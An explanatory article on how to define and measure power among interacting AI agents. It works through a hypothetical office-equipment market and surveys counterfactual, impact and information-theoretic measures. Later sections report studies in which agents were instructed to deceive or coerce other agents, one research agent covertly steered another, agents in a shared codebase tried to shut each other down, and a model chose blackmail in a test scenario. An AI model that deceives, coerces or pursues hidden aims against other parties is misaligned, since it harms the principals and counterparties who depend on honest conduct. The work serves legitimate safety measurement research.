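# Power among interacting AI systems in multi-party deployments, and how to measure it

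## What a multi-party deployment is and what power means in one

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over several steps by planning, acting, checking the outcome and planning again. Most agents now in commercial use run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and other software turns the model's text into actions such as sending a message or placing an order. At first, companies used these agents only internally. As their suppliers and customers adopt agents too, agents that act for different owners have begun to interact, for example by negotiating a price or editing the same files. Each agent's actions then affect what the others can get.

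Power in a multi-party deployment is, roughly, an agent's ability to change what other agents do or how their shared work turns out. Sociologists and political scientists have argued for about a century over how to define power among people, and for most of that time over how to measure it. Much of their work also applies to software agents, as do some of the problems they never solved.

### Who the parties are

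Every agent in a commercial setting acts on the authority of a person or organisation, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the principal in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. The provider makes the underlying model. The operator sets up and runs the agent, writing its instructions and choosing its tools and permissions. One company can fill all three roles, or they can be split, as when a retailer rents a purchasing agent from a start-up that built it on another firm's model.

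Reid and colleagues treat a firm and its AI vendor as jointly deploying one agent. That seems right for questions of responsibility, but it hides the power a model provider can have over both sides of a deal. Reid and colleagues expect the two sides often to use the same commercial models, and a provider that updates such a model changes the agents on both sides at once. Each running copy of the model still behaves as a separate agent, because it has its own context.

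In a multi-party deployment, agents of two or more principals or operators affect a shared result. The most important distinction for power is whether one organisation controls all the agents or they answer to several. An organisation that controls every agent sets all the goals and permissions and can overrule any of them. An agent there may well influence the others, but the organisation can take that power away. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement singular governance. Under what they call federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment under common rules, which the participants agree among themselves or a platform sets. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure and nobody has authority over the whole. A multi-party deployment can be federated or open.

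The parties in a multi-party deployment need not be separate companies. Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own governing authority as an organisation, down to a single team, so two divisions of one firm with rival budgets can qualify. A company can also end up in a multi-party deployment without deciding to. If it builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the company now shares the system with software it does not control.

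### Deployments in use in 2026

Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in 2026 and found that organisations still seldom connect agents to one another by design. Several of the best-known cross-company systems have an agent on one side and a person on the other. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within limits fixed in advance, but the suppliers' negotiators are human. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for shipping firms such as DHL, mostly with human carriers. Some trials, such as Anthropic's Project Deal, have put agents on both sides.

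On the online marketplace that Amazon governs, large retailers run automated pricing agents, from vendors such as Revionics, that change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. These agents compete with each other and are also subject to the marketplace's ranking algorithm, which none of their owners wrote.

Shared codebases are the other existing example of a multi-party deployment. Contributors to OpenClaw, an open-source project for building personal agents, use several different coding agents in parallel to write much of its code, under a common licence and with human maintainers reviewing the work. This arrangement depends on compatible goals. Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that when Anthropic gave agents conflicting goals in one codebase, the agents tried to shut each other down.

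### An example with five agents

A small invented market can show most of the difficulties. A company uses a buying agent, B, to order office equipment. Two supplier agents, A and C, compete for the order. A marketplace agent, M, ranks their offers and shows B the ranked list, though B can see the offers unranked if it asks. A compliance agent, K, must approve the purchase. A deal therefore needs B, K and at least one supplier, but not M.

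Suppose A wins the order. A's sales message may have persuaded B, or M may have put A at the top of the list and B never looked further down. K's published rules may have deterred C from making a serious offer. Or B might have picked A's desks whatever anyone did. Each explanation is consistent with the same receipt, but they differ on which agent had power, if any did.

### Weber, Dahl and Lukes

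Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*, gave the classic definition of power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out its own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Weber recognised that this definition was broad, since almost any quality or circumstance might put someone in such a position, so he also defined a narrower concept, imperative control, as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. A monopolist who can dictate terms to its trading partners has power in the broad sense but no imperative control over them. In the example, K has a recognised right to refuse. M gives no orders to anyone, so any power it has is of the monopolist's kind.

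Robert Dahl, a political scientist writing in 1957, wanted something that researchers could calculate. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, began from an intuition: one actor has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something the other would not otherwise do. Someone who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, although they all comply. A policeman who turns the traffic down a side street does. To put a number on the difference, Dahl took the probability of the response when the actor acts and subtracted the probability of the same response when it does not:

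amount of power = P(response, given the act) − P(response, given no act)

Suppose the US Senate would vote to raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the president made a televised appeal, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The president's power over that vote through the appeal is the difference, 0.3. A value of zero means the act makes no difference. A negative value means the act makes the outcome less likely, as in Dahl's example of a son who goes swimming because his father has asked him to mow the lawn.

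The formula applies only if the act precedes the response and some connection exists between the two actors. These conditions help catch mistakes about who holds power. Dahl imagines a company president whose every announcement wins instant compliance. An investigator then notices that the head of sales had proposed each policy to the president beforehand, which suggests that the head of sales may hold some of the power. Time-stamped logs make such checks much easier with software agents than they were in Dahl's day. Dahl confined the definition to people and human groups, but the subtraction does not require the actors to be human.

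Steven Lukes thought that definitions like this one missed too much. In *Power: A Radical View*, which *Lukes on power* (2010) quotes, he says that one party exercises power over another when it affects the other in a manner contrary to the other's interests. His "three-dimensional" account covers winning an open conflict, keeping an issue off the agenda, and shaping what others want so that no conflict arises. M could leave C's offer off the first page, or A's messages could change what B treats as a good chair, and neither would appear in the logs as open conflict.

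Lukes's definition needs adjusting for agents because the interests at stake belong to their principals. In the office-equipment deal, they are the interests of the company that wants the desks, and B may serve them badly even if M has no influence on it. Words like "will" and "want" also need care, and an agent's will here means the goal its principal gave it. Reid and colleagues use terms such as "negotiating" for patterns of behaviour and their effects, without claiming human-like intent, and "power" can be used the same way.

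### Power over others and power to get things done

Dahl's definition concerns power over another party, while an older tradition treats power as the ability to bring something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* traces this tradition to Thomas Hobbes, who defined a person's power as the present means to some future good, and to Hanna Pitkin, who pointed out that the word "power" descends from verbs meaning "to be able". M's power over B fits Dahl's definition, and B's power to get desks delivered by Friday fits the older one.

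Power over an agent and power to bring about a result may not be two separate things. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that power to do something also refers to social relations, and that the two are aspects of a single concept. This seems empirically right in a multi-party deployment, where B can get its desks only if a supplier sells and K approves. The distinction is still useful for measurement, because researchers measure power over B by looking for changes in B's behaviour, and power to bring about a result by checking whether the result came about. An agent can score well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, M might completely change B's choice of supplier without affecting whether the company gets its desks.

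### Power that an agent holds without using it

Weber's wording is "in a position to", and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that both Lukes and the philosopher Peter Morriss define power as a disposition, something an actor has even while it does nothing. Suppose that K has approved every purchase for a year. Its record suggests that it has no power over the purchases. But A and C may both have read K's rules and dropped the products that K would have refused. K would then have shaped every offer without rejecting one, and a researcher who applied Dahl's formula only to K's visible acts would miss this. Lukes and Haglund (2005) argue similarly in *Power and Luck* that investors can constrain what politicians do by carrying on their normal business, without lobbying or making threats.

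We therefore cannot determine what power agents hold from logs of what they did. We have to ask, or better, test, what would happen if K refused.

### Power, success and luck

Getting what it wants is weak evidence that an actor has power. Lukes and Haglund use the political theorist Brian Barry's terms to explain why. Luck is the probability that an actor gets what it wants without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying raises that probability. An actor has more power if it remains decisive across a wider range of opposing preferences among the other actors. If Mexico's interests happen to match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will more often see outcomes it likes, but on Barry's account this makes it luckier, not more powerful.

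Selck and Steunenberg (2004), in *Between Power and Luck*, applied the distinction to the European Parliament. They used models of European Union law-making to ask whether the Parliament got what it wanted through its own power or because its position resembled that of other institutions. They found that it had real influence under the co-decision procedure but also benefited from luck.

An advantage that repeats is the hard case. Suppose M sorts offers by delivery time and A's warehouse is nearby, so A comes top every week without doing anything. Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea, would call A "systematically lucky". Lukes and Haglund object that this label makes a human arrangement look like fate, when people set up the institutions that keep producing the advantage and could have set them up differently. In the example, their objection means asking who wrote M's sorting rule and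 whether A had a hand in it. Part of the dispute seems to be about what to hold fixed. Dowding holds the structure fixed and varies the other actors' preferences, while Lukes and Haglund want to vary the structure too. A careful study of A would do both and report the two results.

### Five notions of power

Measurement work on AI agents draws on at least five notions of power. Influence is the change that one agent's behaviour causes in another's, as when A's message steers B away from C's desks. Bargaining power is the ability to win a larger share of the gain from a deal, which the price reflects in the example. Pivotal power belongs to an agent whose participation or vote turns a losing group into a winning one, as K's approval does once B and a supplier have agreed. Positional power comes from what an agent may access, what passes through it and which rules it sets. Capacity is how well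 an agent could achieve a wide range of goals from its current position, whether or not it tries.

M and K show why these shouldn't be reduced to one score per agent. No deal needs M, so M is never pivotal, yet its ranking may decide which supplier gets the money. K can block any deal but may have no effect on the choice between A and C. A single score would have to rank one above the other, and that ranking would depend on how much weight the scorer gave to blocking a deal versus influencing which supplier is chosen.

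Dahl had the same problem when comparing the power of people. A teacher can almost always get each of ten students to turn up for a Friday exam, while the local police can keep about half of the students who park nearby from overstaying the time limit. Dahl saw no valid way to decide who has more power, because the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability can't be combined into a single scale. Power can be compared only between actors whose means, targets and effects are similar enough for the purpose, and the researcher has to decide what counts as similar.

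Formal definitions of power also differ in what they count. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* compares Dahl's definition with one that treats power as the ability to narrow the range of possible outcomes. K looks powerful under the second definition even if it never changes B's mind. *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, by Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues, also considers several measures, in this case of an AI agent's relative power within a workflow.

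### Compared with what?

All of these measures compare what happened with a baseline, which is what would have happened otherwise. In an experiment, the baseline is a run that is the same as the real one except that the influence, agent or model under study is removed or replaced. Much of the disagreement about who has power comes from choosing differently between removal and replacement, or from choosing different replacements.

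In the example of M, with invented numbers, B buys from A in 80% of runs when M lists A first, in 50% when B sees the offers unranked, and in 10% when M lists A last. Listing A first therefore raises the share of runs in which B buys from A by 30 percentage points compared with the unranked list, and by 70 compared with the reversed ranking. Both figures are correct, but the first measures what M adds to a market that could operate without it, while the second measures how much A stands to lose if M moves it from first to last.

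K is a more extreme case. If we remove K, the rules allow no deal, so K seems to control everything. If we instead replace K with an agent that approves every purchase, any deal K would have approved still goes through unchanged, so K seems to have no power over that deal.

Dahl changed baselines in this way because of limits in the data. With two colleagues, he ranked 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. The formula required a comparison with what the Senate does when a senator stays out, but the only usable records were roll-call votes, which show a senator either for or against a bill. The study therefore compared bills a senator supported with bills the senator opposed, which is the 70-point kind of comparison. This created what Dahl called the problem of the chameleon, in which a senator who always guesses how the majority will vote, and votes the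 same way, ranks at the top without influencing anyone.

Chameleons are probably more common among language-model agents than among senators. Reid and colleagues list conformity as a risk factor in groups of agents, because models trained to be agreeable tend to move towards whatever the others seem to think. If a panel of such agents reviewed a purchase, its most pliable member could look like the leader in the voting record.

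Dahl could not rerun the Senate of 1950 with one member silent, but an operator can run the same purchase hundreds of times, with M's ranking switched on in some runs and off in others. In a multi-party deployment, however, usually no single party can do this for the whole system. Reid and colleagues describe how each organisation's logs stay within that organisation, and how neither side can inspect the other's agent. B's owner can rerun B but needs a stand-in for A, which may not bargain as A does.

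Even with a perfect replica, a researcher must choose whether to let A respond to M's removal. A might cut its prices, for example, because it would no longer benefit from the top spot. Holding A's offer fixed measures only what the ranking did to B, while letting A respond measures what the market would look like without M. The results can differ a lot, and readers can't tell from the 30-point figure alone which one was measured.

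## Influence: how to estimate what one agent changes in another

To estimate influence, the change that one agent's behaviour causes in another's, a researcher puts the receiving agent in the same situation many times, delivers the real message in some runs and a neutral one in the others, and compares what the agent does. For supplier A's sales message to the buying agent B, that gives:

influence = P(B picks A | do(A's message)) − P(B picks A | do(neutral message))

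In causal statistics, "do" means that the researcher set the message instead of waiting for one to occur. Suppose B picks A in 62% of runs with A's message and in 35% with a plain list of A's desks and prices. The message's influence is 27 percentage points. The other 35 points come from the desks, the prices and any leanings B already had.

Dahl's subtraction has the same form, but he had to use cases in which the actors themselves chose when to act. If A writes only to buyers who have already asked about its desks, those buyers will pick A more often than others, even if they never read the message. Choosing at random which buyers get the message removes this problem.

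B can also pick C or buy nothing. Suppose that with A's message the shares are 62% for A, 30% for C and 8% for no purchase, and with the neutral message they are 35%, 50% and 15%. A's message then lowers C's share by 20 points and the no-purchase share by 7. Half the sum of the absolute differences measures the whole change in one figure, again 27 points here. That figure is useful when the researcher doesn't know in advance which action a message will favour.

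### Choosing the neutral message

Estimates of influence can depend heavily on what replaces the message. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) tested teams of four agents in which a coordinator sent a recommendation to an executor, which then took a single action. Zhu generated each recommendation once, froze everything up to that point, and gave the executor the real message, no message, or a neutral message in the same format. The executor broke a policy in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with the neutral one, and 1.0% with none. The estimated influence on violations was 16.4 percentage points compared with the neutral message and 20.3 compared with no message.

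Part of that gap arises because an executor did less overall when it received no message. On versions of the tasks that no rule blocked, it succeeded 56% of the time with no message, 66% with the neutral message and 97% with the real one.

Averages can also hide effects that point in opposite directions. In a follow-up run, Zhu sorted the messages by what they recommended. Advice to act straight away led to violations in 218 of 219 cases, compared with 21 of the same 219 with a neutral message. Advice to check the rules first led to no violations in 713 cases, compared with 39 with a neutral message. Most messages gave the second kind of advice, which reduced violations, but the first kind increased them so much that the average effect was still a rise of 16.5 percentage points.

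Even meaningless text can change behaviour. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open-weight models play repeated two-player games and estimated how often each would switch between its two actions from one round to the next. They replayed the same decisions with the partner's real message, with several substitutes and with no message. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the real message reduced switching by 13 points compared with no message and by 21 points compared with filler text presented as the partner's. In Granite 3.3 8B, it had almost no effect compared with no message but reduced switching by 10 points compared with the same filler. The filler was a poor neutral baseline because it made all four models switch more than they did with no message.

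Substitutes that a researcher writes by hand may have the opposite fault. In *Thought Branches* (2025), a study of sentences within a single model's reasoning, handwritten edits barely changed how often a model chose blackmail in a test scenario, while replacement sentences sampled from the model itself cut the rate by up to 100% for some targets. A receiving agent might likewise react little to a substitute that doesn't read like the messages it usually receives.

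One remedy is to sample the substitute message from the sender. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method called C3 that fixes the history up to a decision, samples alternative messages from one agent and compares the results. But A's alternatives would mostly be other sales pitches, so this comparison would show what A gained from its choice of words, while comparing with the plain price list shows what A gained from pitching at all. Both are reasonable to measure, and a published figure should come with the text of the substitute.

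### Replacing outputs across a whole workflow

To compare all the agents in a workflow, a researcher can change each one's output in turn and re-run everything after it. Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025), in *CAIR*, built a method of this kind, the Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker. It first runs the workflow normally on a test query. Then, for each agent call, a language model rewrites the output to be as different as possible while still a valid answer, and the rest of the workflow runs again. The score combines three changes:

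OC = FOC − AF × AOC

score = 0.6 × OC + 0.4 × WC

FOC is how far the rewrite moved the workflow's final output, and AOC is how far it moved the agent's own output. Both are distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. AF is the share of agent calls still unfinished when the agent starts, which is 3/4 for the second of four. WC counts the changes in which agents ran and in what order. If the second of four outputs moves by 0.6 and the final output by 0.5, OC is 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.05. The subtraction keeps an agent from scoring highly just because its rewrite was drastic.

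A chain of language-model calls generated the test set of 30 workflows with 230 distinct functions. Nobody knew the true influence of each agent, so Giloni and colleagues used a proxy. For each function, they fitted a statistical model to 150 recorded runs and calculated how much each agent contributed to the model's predictions. CAIR's top-ranked agent matched the proxy's for 76.1% of queries, and its full ranking matched for 29.3%. For eigenvector centrality, a score based only on the map of connections between agents, the figures were 49.3% and 8.7%.

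The 76% figure covers three kinds of workflow, and CAIR beat centrality at finding the top agent in only one of them. Where a router picks one of several branches, CAIR identified the proxy's top agent 93% of the time and centrality never did. With a central orchestrator, both methods identified it every time, and in fixed chains centrality did better, at 48% against CAIR's 35%. The proxy is itself correlational, so agreement with it is weak evidence of accuracy, although human checkers mostly preferred CAIR's ranking where the two differed.

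Embedding distance seems a poor fit for the office-equipment market. A purchase order that names C instead of A is almost the same text, yet it sends the money to a different company. A better outcome variable would be the supplier or the price. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* gives the general form, in which U is any measure of how the run turned out:

effect of an event = U(original run) − U(re-run without the event)

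CAIR also needs every agent's output and the ability to restart the workflow from any point, but B's owner has neither for A or M.

An agent can change an outcome without influencing another agent. If A reserves a van for Friday, the desks may arrive sooner because B changed its order in response, or just because the van is available. Here, influence means only the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) defines this part, and *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) splits the total effect between agents' later actions and changes in the environment.

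### What the other agent stands to gain or lose

Some measures track the receiver's results and not its behaviour. Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define the impact of agent i on agent j as the gap between the best and the worst that i could do to j:

impact of i on j = max Q_j − min Q_j, taken over i's possible actions

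Q_j is the future reward that agent j can expect, given the situation and what every agent does. If A can deliver on time, deliver late or cancel, and these are worth 10, 7 and 2 to B, A's impact on B is 8, the gap between the best and worst outcomes for B. The state impact measurement averages this gap over the actions agents take in one situation, and the total impact measurement averages it over all the situations that arise.

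Pieroth and colleagues tested the total measure on a game in which three agents collect coins on a grid. Agent 1 could make both of the others lose points by taking their coins, and agent 2 could do the same only to agent 3. The estimates matched this pattern, even though they were computed without using the rules. Pieroth and colleagues also proved that the error in the total measure is at most twice the largest error in the estimated Q values. But because the measure subtracts a minimum from a maximum, random errors produce positive scores, so agents that have no effect on each other appear to have a small one.

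These agents chose from a short list of moves. An agent that writes text can send too many different messages for anyone to search them all for the best and worst. Impact also differs from influence in a more basic way, because it measures what A could do to B's results rather than how A changes B's behavior. A late delivery from A can seriously hurt B's results even if B does nothing differently.

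Ward and Hexmoor, in *Deception as a Means for Power among Collaborative Agents*, used an earlier measure that requires both a change of plan and a loss:

power of a message = value of the plan without it − value of the plan with it

In their example, an agent has a plan worth 0.5. A message with outdated information leads it to switch to a plan that it expects to be worth 0.7 but is really worth 0.3. The sender's power is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, even though the sender meant no harm. A helpful message gets a negative score. If A's pitch led B to switch from a desk worth 0.5 to one worth 0.6, A's power would be −0.1, and a reader who saw only this score might conclude that A had no influence over B.

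This definition is close to Lukes's, in which power is exercised against someone's interests. It also means total power can grow while everyone does worse. In Ward and Hexmoor's simulation of five agents competing for land, average power was highest and average performance lowest when all five were highly deceptive.

### Measures from information theory

Transfer entropy needs no re-runs, which makes it attractive where each company can see only its own agent and the messages that pass between them. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced it to separate real exchange from a shared history or shared inputs. It measures how much better A's past helps us predict B's next action when we already know B's own past:

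T(A→B) = Σ p(b′, b, a) × log₂ [ p(b′ | b, a) / p(b′ | b) ]

Here b′ is B's next action, b is B's past and a is A's past. The result is in bits and is zero if A's past adds nothing. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) extends the idea to written exchanges by using language models to estimate how meaning passes from one text to the next.

However, one agent's behavior can predict another's without causing it. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) points out that transfer entropy is still an observed correlation, even though it has a direction. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) applied a standard significance test to pairs of learning agents that came from separate runs and had never interacted. In two games, the test falsely reported influence in 100% and 99.95%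 of the pairs.

The false alarms arose from drift, because each agent experimented less as its training went on and both records therefore changed steadily. The test assesses significance by shuffling one record, which removes its drift. When Papadopoulos and Psannis shuffled only within blocks of training time, false alarms fell to 5.25% and 5.50%, close to the intended 5%. With four learners in one of the games, the rate was still 9.8%. Any two drifting records can produce this error, so it is an obvious risk with pricing agents that both follow the season.

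An older measure combines information theory with intervention. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents during training for changing what others did, and found that this helped them to coordinate. For one sender and one receiver, the reward is:

c = Σ p(b | m) × log₂ [ p(b | m) / p(b) ]

The sum runs over B's possible actions b, and m is the message A sent. The baseline p(b) averages B's behaviour over all the messages A might have sent, weighted by how likely A was to send each. Over many runs, the average reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much one action reveals about the other.

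That baseline makes the score depend on how often A sends each message, even if B's response to each one stays the same. With the earlier figures of 62% and 35%, the pitch scores about 0.053 bits if A sends it half the time and the price list otherwise. The score falls to about 0.002 bits if A sends the pitch 90% of the time, because the baseline then consists almost entirely of pitches, and to zero if A always sends it.

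Jaques and colleagues also explain that the comparison has to hold the receiver's memory fixed, or earlier events will distort the result. For a language-model agent, much of this memory is the text in its context, which its operator can save and restore.

### Three hard cases

The measures give different results when two agents agree for independent reasons, when one message backs up another, and when an agent complies before anyone asks.

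| Measure | Two copies of a model agree | A second message would do the same job | An agent complies in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with one message changed, including CAIR | Correctly finds no influence | Misses or understates it | Misses it |
| Impact measures | Near zero, with some upward error | Understate it | Detect a threat, not its effect |
| Transfer entropy | Can report false influence | Unreliable | Can reverse the direction |
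| Causal influence reward | Correct if it tests the real receiver | Misses or understates it | Misses it |
| Ward and Hexmoor | Correctly finds no power | Misses it | Misses it |

Suppose A and C run on the same model and raise their prices in the same weeks. They might be copying each other, or both might be reacting to the price of steel. Lorè and colleagues paired copies of Qwen that exchanged no messages. In one game, both agents switched actions every round in 591 of 600 pairs, and in 73% of those pairs they switched in step. The agents could see each other's earlier moves, but tit-for-tat can't produce in-step switching. Lorè and colleagues suggest that each copy may avoid repeating its own last move.

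Transfer entropy would work well in that game, since each agent's own past predicts its next move. It would fail if A checked steel prices on Monday and C checked them on Tuesday, because A's Monday quote would predict C's Tuesday quote. Replay works in both cases. The researcher changes the quote that C sees from A, and if C's own quote stays the same, A had no influence on it.

Agreement between two agents doesn't show whether one influenced the other. In *Mutual Influence AI*, Oujezsky and Novak (2025) gave agents an "influence factor", the average of their trust scores for their peers, and reported that overlap between two agents' proposals rose from 0.19 to 0.50. But the round with the factor always came second, so the rise could mean that one agent moved the other or that both revised towards the same answer. *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026) offers a partial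 check by scoring how far an agent's output depends on outside text and how far on knowledge stored in the model. Heavy use of stored knowledge would point towards shared training as the source of the agreement.

Testing one message at a time can miss influence when two messages give the same information. Suppose A warns B that C's chairs are under recall, and M shows B the same warning. B avoids C in 90% of runs if it sees at least one warning and in 40% if it sees neither. Removing either warning alone leaves the rate at 90%, so the test gives each an influence of zero, although together they raise the rate by 50 points.

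The Shapley value solves the accounting problem by averaging what each message adds over all possible arrival orders. This gives A and M 25 points each. Causal Agent Replay, another method in the *Cost-Utility Alignment* survey, uses this approach to detect redundant events, and some power indices for voting use the same averaging.

If M warns B only when A has stayed silent, the estimate of A's influence on B depends on whether the researcher lets M react. A's warning makes a difference of 50 points if the researcher keeps M silent, but no difference if M can step in. B needs a warning in both cases, but in the second it can get one from M.

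Logs are even less help when two sources move in step. *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (2011) shows that the apparent influence may then come from either source or both, and that only an intervention can distinguish these cases. Controlling for the second source when calculating transfer entropy doesn't solve the problem. James, Barnett and Crutchfield explain in *Information Flows?* (2015) that this removes the information the two sources share and adds information that exists only in their combination. In one of their examples, two random inputs together determine a third series, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, yet the transfer entropy from each input alone is zero.

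**Compliance in advance.** Suppose again that C has dropped a desk because of K's published rules, and K approves everything that is left. Replacing K's approval message with a neutral one doesn't change C's offer, because C made it earlier. Transfer entropy may even indicate influence from C to K, since C's offers come before K's decisions.

The impact measures work better if K is free to refuse any offer, since C would always lose the sale if K refused. But K would get the same score if C had ignored the rules and its offer had happened to comply. And if the rules oblige K to approve every compliant desk, K has only one possible action and scores zero. To find the effect, the researcher has to intervene before C makes an offer, by giving C different rules or telling it that K approves everything, and then see what C offers. This is still an intervention on C's behaviour, but it works by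 changing what C expects K to do.

### What re-running costs

The same prompt doesn't always produce the same action. Zhu repeated 192 cases without changing anything, and in 14 of them, or 7.3%, the executor's action differed between runs. One replay therefore can't show that a message changed the action. Even with 100 runs of each kind, the 27-point estimate for A's message is uncertain by about 13 points either way from chance alone.

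Replaying only the runs that went wrong can overstate the benefit of hiding a message, because it misses the violations that hiding the message causes in other runs. In Zhu's follow-up, hiding the message prevented 209 of 218 violations (96%) but produced 31 in cases that previously had none. Across all 959 cases, the violation rate fell by 18.6 percentage points.

The computation needed grows quickly with the length of the workflow. CAIR needs about J(J + 1)/2 agent calls for a query that originally took J, because each change means re-running everything after it. The slowest analysis that Giloni and colleagues observed had 13 calls and took 24 minutes. They estimated that 15 queries with 70 calls each would take about a week. That estimate assumes one re-run per change, so twenty repeats would need roughly twenty times as many calls, although many could run in parallel. An exact Shapley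 calculation for ten messages requires 1,024 combinations, each with its own repeats.

Freezing the history and replaying one decision, as Zhu did, takes far fewer resources. B's owner could do this thousands of times with saved messages from A, without A's cooperation. But the replay would stop at B's choice, so it would leave out K's verdict and any new offer C makes in reply.

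## How agents move one another: persuasion, deception, threats and imitation

In the office-equipment market, supplier A's message made the buying agent B 27 percentage points more likely to pick A. The message could have accurately described A's desks, lied about C's delivery times or threatened to file a complaint about B's owner. The difference matters to the company paying for the desks and to anyone trying to predict B's next purchase, since an agent that ignores threats may still believe lies.

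*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts deliberate influence by what it changes in the target. Persuasion uses information, arguments or framings to make the target prefer the requested action. Deception leads the target to act on a false belief about the facts. Coercion makes some of the target's options worse by threatening or imposing harm. An agent that can't suffer can still be coerced, because it depends on tools, finished tasks and performance records that another agent can put at risk.

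### The instruction and the attempt

Smith and colleagues ran pairs of agents in five settings. In some runs they instructed one agent, the influencer, to persuade, deceive or coerce the other, and in baseline runs they gave it no such instruction. They compared outcomes across all runs to measure the effect of giving the instruction. In a second comparison, they kept only the instructed runs in which the influencer attempted the method and broke none of the study's other rules, and the baseline runs in which it attempted none of the three methods.

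The two figures can differ because agents don't always follow instructions. Some refuse to threaten anyone, which brings the first figure closer to zero, and some lie when their instructions allow only honest argument. Operators can use the first figure to estimate what happens if someone deploys an agent with this instruction. It is also the safer estimate, because Smith and colleagues decided which runs got the instruction. The second figure seems closer to the effect of a threat itself, but calculating it means selecting runs by what the influencer did after the run began. If an agent threatens only after the target has refused, the runs with threats are the difficult ones, and threats will look weaker than they are.

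A standard correction keeps all the runs and scales up the first figure:

effect of an attempt = (average outcome with the instruction − average outcome without it) / (attempt rate with the instruction − attempt rate without it)

Suppose that instructing A to threaten B raises B's acceptance rate by 6 percentage points, and that A threatens in 30% of the instructed runs and in none of the others. If the instruction affects acceptance only by making A threaten, an attempted threat raises the rate by 6/0.3 = 20 points. Smith and colleagues found that this assumption holds only in part, so the 20-point estimate is too high.

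### Two assistants schedule a meeting

In one setting, two personal assistants negotiate a meeting time for their users. The influencer scores 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an inconvenient slot or no meeting. Smith and colleagues tested six models as influencers against three as targets, with about 2,000 runs for each instruction.

| Instruction to the influencer | Preferred slot | Acceptable slot | Costly slot or no deal | Mean score |
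|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (negotiate fairly) | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0.5% | 0.511 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 35.0% | 0.506 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.782 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.544 |

After adjusting for which models were paired, deception raised the influencer's score by about 0.28 in both comparisons. Persuasion and coercion also won the preferred slot far more often than fair negotiation did, but failed talks offset most of the gain. Coercion's estimated effect was about +0.05 across all runs and −0.06 with attempts only, and neither differed significantly from zero after correction for multiple tests.

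The mean score does not show how much the instructions changed the results. Half the sum of the absolute differences from the baseline row is 68 points for persuasion, 80 for deception and 95 for coercion. Coercion changed the results most by this measure, but the influencer gained almost nothing from it on average. An agent can therefore greatly disrupt a negotiation without benefiting much.

Some of the change came from the influencer's own conduct. Influencers in the baseline runs nearly always gave up their preferred slot, while in every run that ended without a meeting the influencer had insisted on it. The coercion instructions forbade any concession, and the study had no baseline in which the influencer refused to concede but made no threats, so we can't tell how much the threats added to the effect of that refusal. A configuration mistake also ended the coercion talks after eight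 turns instead of twelve. Every failed coercion talk hit that limit, so coercion would probably have scored higher with the full twelve.

As the target, Claude Sonnet 4.6 conceded the influencer's preferred slot in 1% of the persuasion runs, 13% of the coercion runs and 53% of the deception runs. It usually responded to persuasion by offering a compromise, which the influencer usually turned down. Google's Gemma 4 31B conceded in 47%, 79% and 82% of runs respectively. Lies may have worked on all the targets because a target can weigh an argument or decide to put up with a threat, but cannot check another person's diary.

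In the three settings where the target reviewed the influencer's requests, all three instructions raised approval rates overall, and deception raised them most.

The last setting paired two research agents that worked on the same machine-learning problem and shared a forum. In some runs one agent, the influencer, had a hidden aim of drawing the other, the target, away from its assigned line of research. The influencer could use only forum posts and was instructed not to make up facts. A language model then judged from the target's work whether it had moved substantially towards the influencer's topic. The hidden aim raised the rate of such moves by 21 percentage points on average, and by more than 62 when one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to influence another. Of the 23 pairings that Smith and colleagues could test, 12 showed a significant rise and none showed a significant fall.

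The length of the exchange also seemed to matter. In one pairing, the target changed direction in 3 of 15 eight-session runs (20%) and in 64% of 207 sixteen-session runs. Fifteen runs is a small sample, but a brief test could easily miss influence that builds up over many posts.

### Imitation

An agent can influence another without trying to. If B sees that another company's buying agent skipped its compliance check and still got its desks, B may skip K's check too.

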